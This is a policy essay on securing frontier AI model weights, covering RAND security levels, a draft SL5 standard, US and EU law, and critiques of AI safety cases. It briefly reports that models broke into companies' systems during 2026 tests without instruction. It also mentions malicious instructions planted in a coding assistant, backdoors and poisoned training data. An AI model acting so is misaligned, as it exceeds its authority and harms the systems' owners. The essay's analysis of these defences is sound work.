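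The findings on verification are the most relevant to AI. Officials enforcing the health privacy rules at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, and found widespread violations when they began auditing a sample. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords, and the department now requires many contractors to hire outside assessors. AI developers mostly assess themselves, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do much better.

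Enforcement would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke, but AI developers have no equivalent licence.

Mitch and colleagues had little data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they couldn't establish which approach protects best. Their four elements describe how to get companies to follow a standard, and a company can follow a poor one. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

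They outline four options for AI. Congress could impose binding standards, the government could buy only from developers that meet its requirements, an industry body could certify its members, or companies and agencies could simply cooperate. They judge that binding standards would provide the most security and cost the industry the most. In their example, a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model would have to defend it against states, accept regular break-in tests by government specialists and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million.

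A fixed computing threshold is easy to check but would soon become outdated. If better algorithms kept halving the computing needed every eight months, as they did until 2023, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with only a tenth as many about 27 months later. The new model would be equally dangerous but would fall below the threshold for the strictest rules.

### A draft standard for SL5

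RAND's report named the protection a developer would need against the most capable states but left much of the engineering unspecified. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to specify it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their non-profit task force consulted former government officials, data centre companies and security staff from leading AI developers. They describe version 0.1, dated March 2026, as preliminary.

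The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds what a particular setting needs. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which actions. The overlay directs developers to focus on operations that involve the most sensitive models, and requires at least one approver to hold the highest internal clearance. NIST is also preparing its own overlays for AI, but says organisations don't have to use them.

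Thiergart and colleagues start with whatever takes years to prepare:

- **Facilities.** Sensitive work would take place in rooms built to the standards that American intelligence agencies use, with shielding against stray signals and no windows unless safety codes require them.
- **Hardware.** AI chips would need to protect a model even if the computer around them were compromised. Current chips only partly do this, and manufacturers need years to change a design.
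- **Staff.** Employees would fall into five levels of vetting and monitoring, and nobody could be alone in the most sensitive areas.

The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company that waits to build an SL5 facility until it needs one will not have it in time.

One requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Like the spring-loaded valve in Idaho National Laboratory's method, it should work even after everything else has failed. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection can carry only ten gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled every computer inside would still need 200 days to send them all out. Power companies have no equally simple barrier against a blackout, so in this respect a model may be easier to protect than a grid.

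Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, as developers sometimes do. Such training requires moving huge amounts of data between sites, and under the draft, large transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The researchers also don't know whether private vetting can stop a foreign state's recruits without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

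The weakest part of the draft is the inspection. The intelligence agencies' standards call for official approval of a secure room, but the draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve it. This is a poor arrangement for the highest level of security in the industry, given what auditors found in health care and defence contracting. Nothing about the buildings or chips requires the company to approve its own work, so a regulator could adopt the technical requirements and appoint somebody else to approve the result.

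### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. The theft of a model is itself a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, by which time a report can do little about the theft.

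The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and equipment that hold it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Companies that sign must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

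The code therefore improves on SB 53 by making a developer state its threat model, but the developer still writes most of that model. The minimum also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of the insiders who have the most access.

Federal law may follow, as six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would receive the incident reports. FAI, an American think tank, explains that large developers would need certification that they follow their chosen safety framework, while only very large ones would have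 an outside body judge whether their practices are good enough. Certifying only that a developer follows its chosen framework could leave a weak plan in place.

Other House proposals concern security more directly. Roll Call describes a draft under which developers' public frameworks would cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how well those weights are protected.

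In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, which would require a security programme covering weights, training computers and staff, regular break-in tests that include insiders, and a report to the government within 15 days of discovering a theft. Developers would also have to tell the government what kinds of weakness the tests found and whether they had fixed them. The proposal is stricter than SB 53, but it only requires protection to match "the consequences of compromise", which the developer would be the first to assess. None of these laws or proposals specifies an attacker in the way the NRC does.

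### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The US government could also add AI to its list of critical infrastructure sectors. In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the president should do so. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, specialised chipmakers and the services that deliver AI to customers.

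CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector: its parts serve a common function, their disruption would do serious national harm, existing rules fall short, and the sector would benefit from coordination. ARI thinks AI passes all four. One of its examples is a July 2025 attack that put malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained an error, and no single customer could have protected the others.

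Designation would give AI a lead federal agency, a place in the national risk plan, and duties under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with companies. This could help with attacks that no company can see alone, such as the distillation campaigns. The White House memo of April 2026 directed federal agencies to work with companies on sharing information about those campaigns, and a lead agency could coordinate that work.

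Designation as critical infrastructure would do much less to raise security standards directly. ARI acknowledges that designation isn't enough by separately asking Congress for enforceable standards. Many water utilities lacked basic protections even though water was already a designated sector.

The government's 2024 decision not to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy also counts against the proposal. Officials explained that space was already part of many other sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has no regulator equal to its risks and faces unusual threats, such as stolen weights and poisoned training data. That is a good answer to the objection about the bioeconomy but a weaker one to the objection about space, because ARI's own evidence shows AI, like space systems, spreading through other sectors, including government,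 finance, energy and software. A lead agency for AI would have to work out how to divide authority with each existing agency.

### Cost and slower research

Critics of heavy regulation argue that it would slow American developers but not their foreign rivals, and that large companies could absorb the expense more easily than small ones. Mitch and colleagues provide some support for the second concern, reporting that security rules have deterred some small firms from defence work.

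*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale data centres at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who wrote it and was first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, wants the government to own these data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. SL5 would also slow research. Under the SL5 draft, all code on the systems that hold the weights would need testing and a digital signature before it ran, so nobody could write and run code there interactively. Researchers could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network.

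Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't pay for enough security on their own. They bear only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and a backdoor might cost them nothing until a war. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. The second reason supports binding rules, because each company could then spend the money knowing that its rivals had to as well. But American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so this argument only partly answers the critics.

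Nevo's main reply is that the country should create "optionality" by developing secure chips, buildings and vetting now and deciding later whether to use them. A small secure site could run finished models before anyone paid for a site large enough to train them. This approach would avoid most of the loss of speed in the meantime, and the country will have the option later only if it starts building early.

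Preparing security measures in advance but activating them only when needed works less well against theft than against most dangers. A flood barrier protects a city if someone closes it before the water arrives, but security that a developer activates in 2029 can't protect weights that a spy copied in 2028. Developers would need to activate the measures before a model became worth stealing, and in practice they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

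### Openly published models

Guarding one company's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. Nuclear security doesn't have this problem because plutonium isn't freely available. SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, and the EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download. Both rules make sense because they avoid making companies guard weights that are already public or less capable than public ones.

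Security for closed models therefore delays others from gaining their capabilities. If openly published models will match a stolen one within a year, the value of the protection is the harm it prevents during that year. The delay could still be very valuable for a model that finds flaws in software, because defenders need time to fix them, but it would rarely justify a shielded building for a model that only writes better marketing copy.

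In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to stop letting developers publish very capable models. The American government accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 largely because filters blocked dangerous requests, but people who download a model can remove its filters. Leicht advises supporters of open models to look for ways to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can train them back in. Until such a method exists, strict security for closed models will be hard to reconcile with publishing equally dangerous open ones.

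### Who would control the models

Leicht's larger worry is that each reasonable security measure gives the state more control over who may build and use advanced AI. Under current American policy, the NSA decides which models concern national security, and the criteria will be classified. The government has already used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market temporarily, and it has refused to publish its framework for access to new models. Once the relevant facts are secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they are qualified to decide.

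Leicht accepts government involvement, because the dangers are real and officials will act on them anyway. The better course is to divide the power. Civilian agencies should keep a role, Congress should pass a law soon, and independent evaluators should become good enough that officials have little reason to move the work inside the intelligence agencies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can do some of this work.

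This division suits decisions about whether a model is safe to release better than it suits the protection of weights. Stopping a foreign state requires secret intelligence and realistic test attacks by skilled hackers, and governments have most of both. Nevo, for example, wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems. A possible compromise is the nuclear industry's approach, in which a civilian commission sets the rules. The exact weapons the attacker is assumed to have are secret, but anyone can read the general description of the attacker and object to it.

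### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear power while discarding the methods that made nuclear power safer.

They base those methods on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Engineers estimate how likely a failure is and how many people it would harm. Public institutions then decide how much risk people should have to accept. Finally, the builder has to show that a particular system, used in a particular place, stays within that limit, a step safety engineers call a safety case. The limits are often numerical. For instance, a protective system rated at the third of four standard "safety integrity levels" should fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

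Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its limits on risk. A company may offer a "safety case" that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. An official who knows safety cases from other industries could mistake this for the same kind of assurance. Khlaaf and West add that talk of a race with China makes the lower standard seem patriotic, although unreliable models in weapons or power plants would give China more to exploit. They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough once it outperforms the average person, because AI systems and people fail in different ways. For example, a model that makes fewer switching errors than human operators might still make the same error on the same day at every company that uses it.

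The criticism is persuasive about who should decide how secure AI developers must be. RAND's levels describe attackers clearly, but they don't establish which level of security the public is entitled to, and developers have been deciding that themselves. Designating AI as critical infrastructure could even make matters worse, if officials took the label to mean that the technology was ready for critical uses.

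Numerical limits are a less convincing remedy for deliberate attacks. Failure rates work for parts that wear out at random, but an attacker chooses when to act and can keep trying. The Triton attackers, for example, targeted a safety system designed for random failures. The NRC describes the attackers that its plants must defeat rather than defining them by a failure rate, and a public body could do the same for AI developers.

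Part of the paper is also out of date. Khlaaf and West called it speculative to say that models can do harm autonomously, but in 2026 models broke into real companies' systems during tests without anyone telling them to.

The SL5 draft avoids one of the faults they describe, because it reproduces NIST's established controls word for word and adds to them instead of giving old terms new meanings. But it applies only to models above a capability threshold, which each developer sets for itself.
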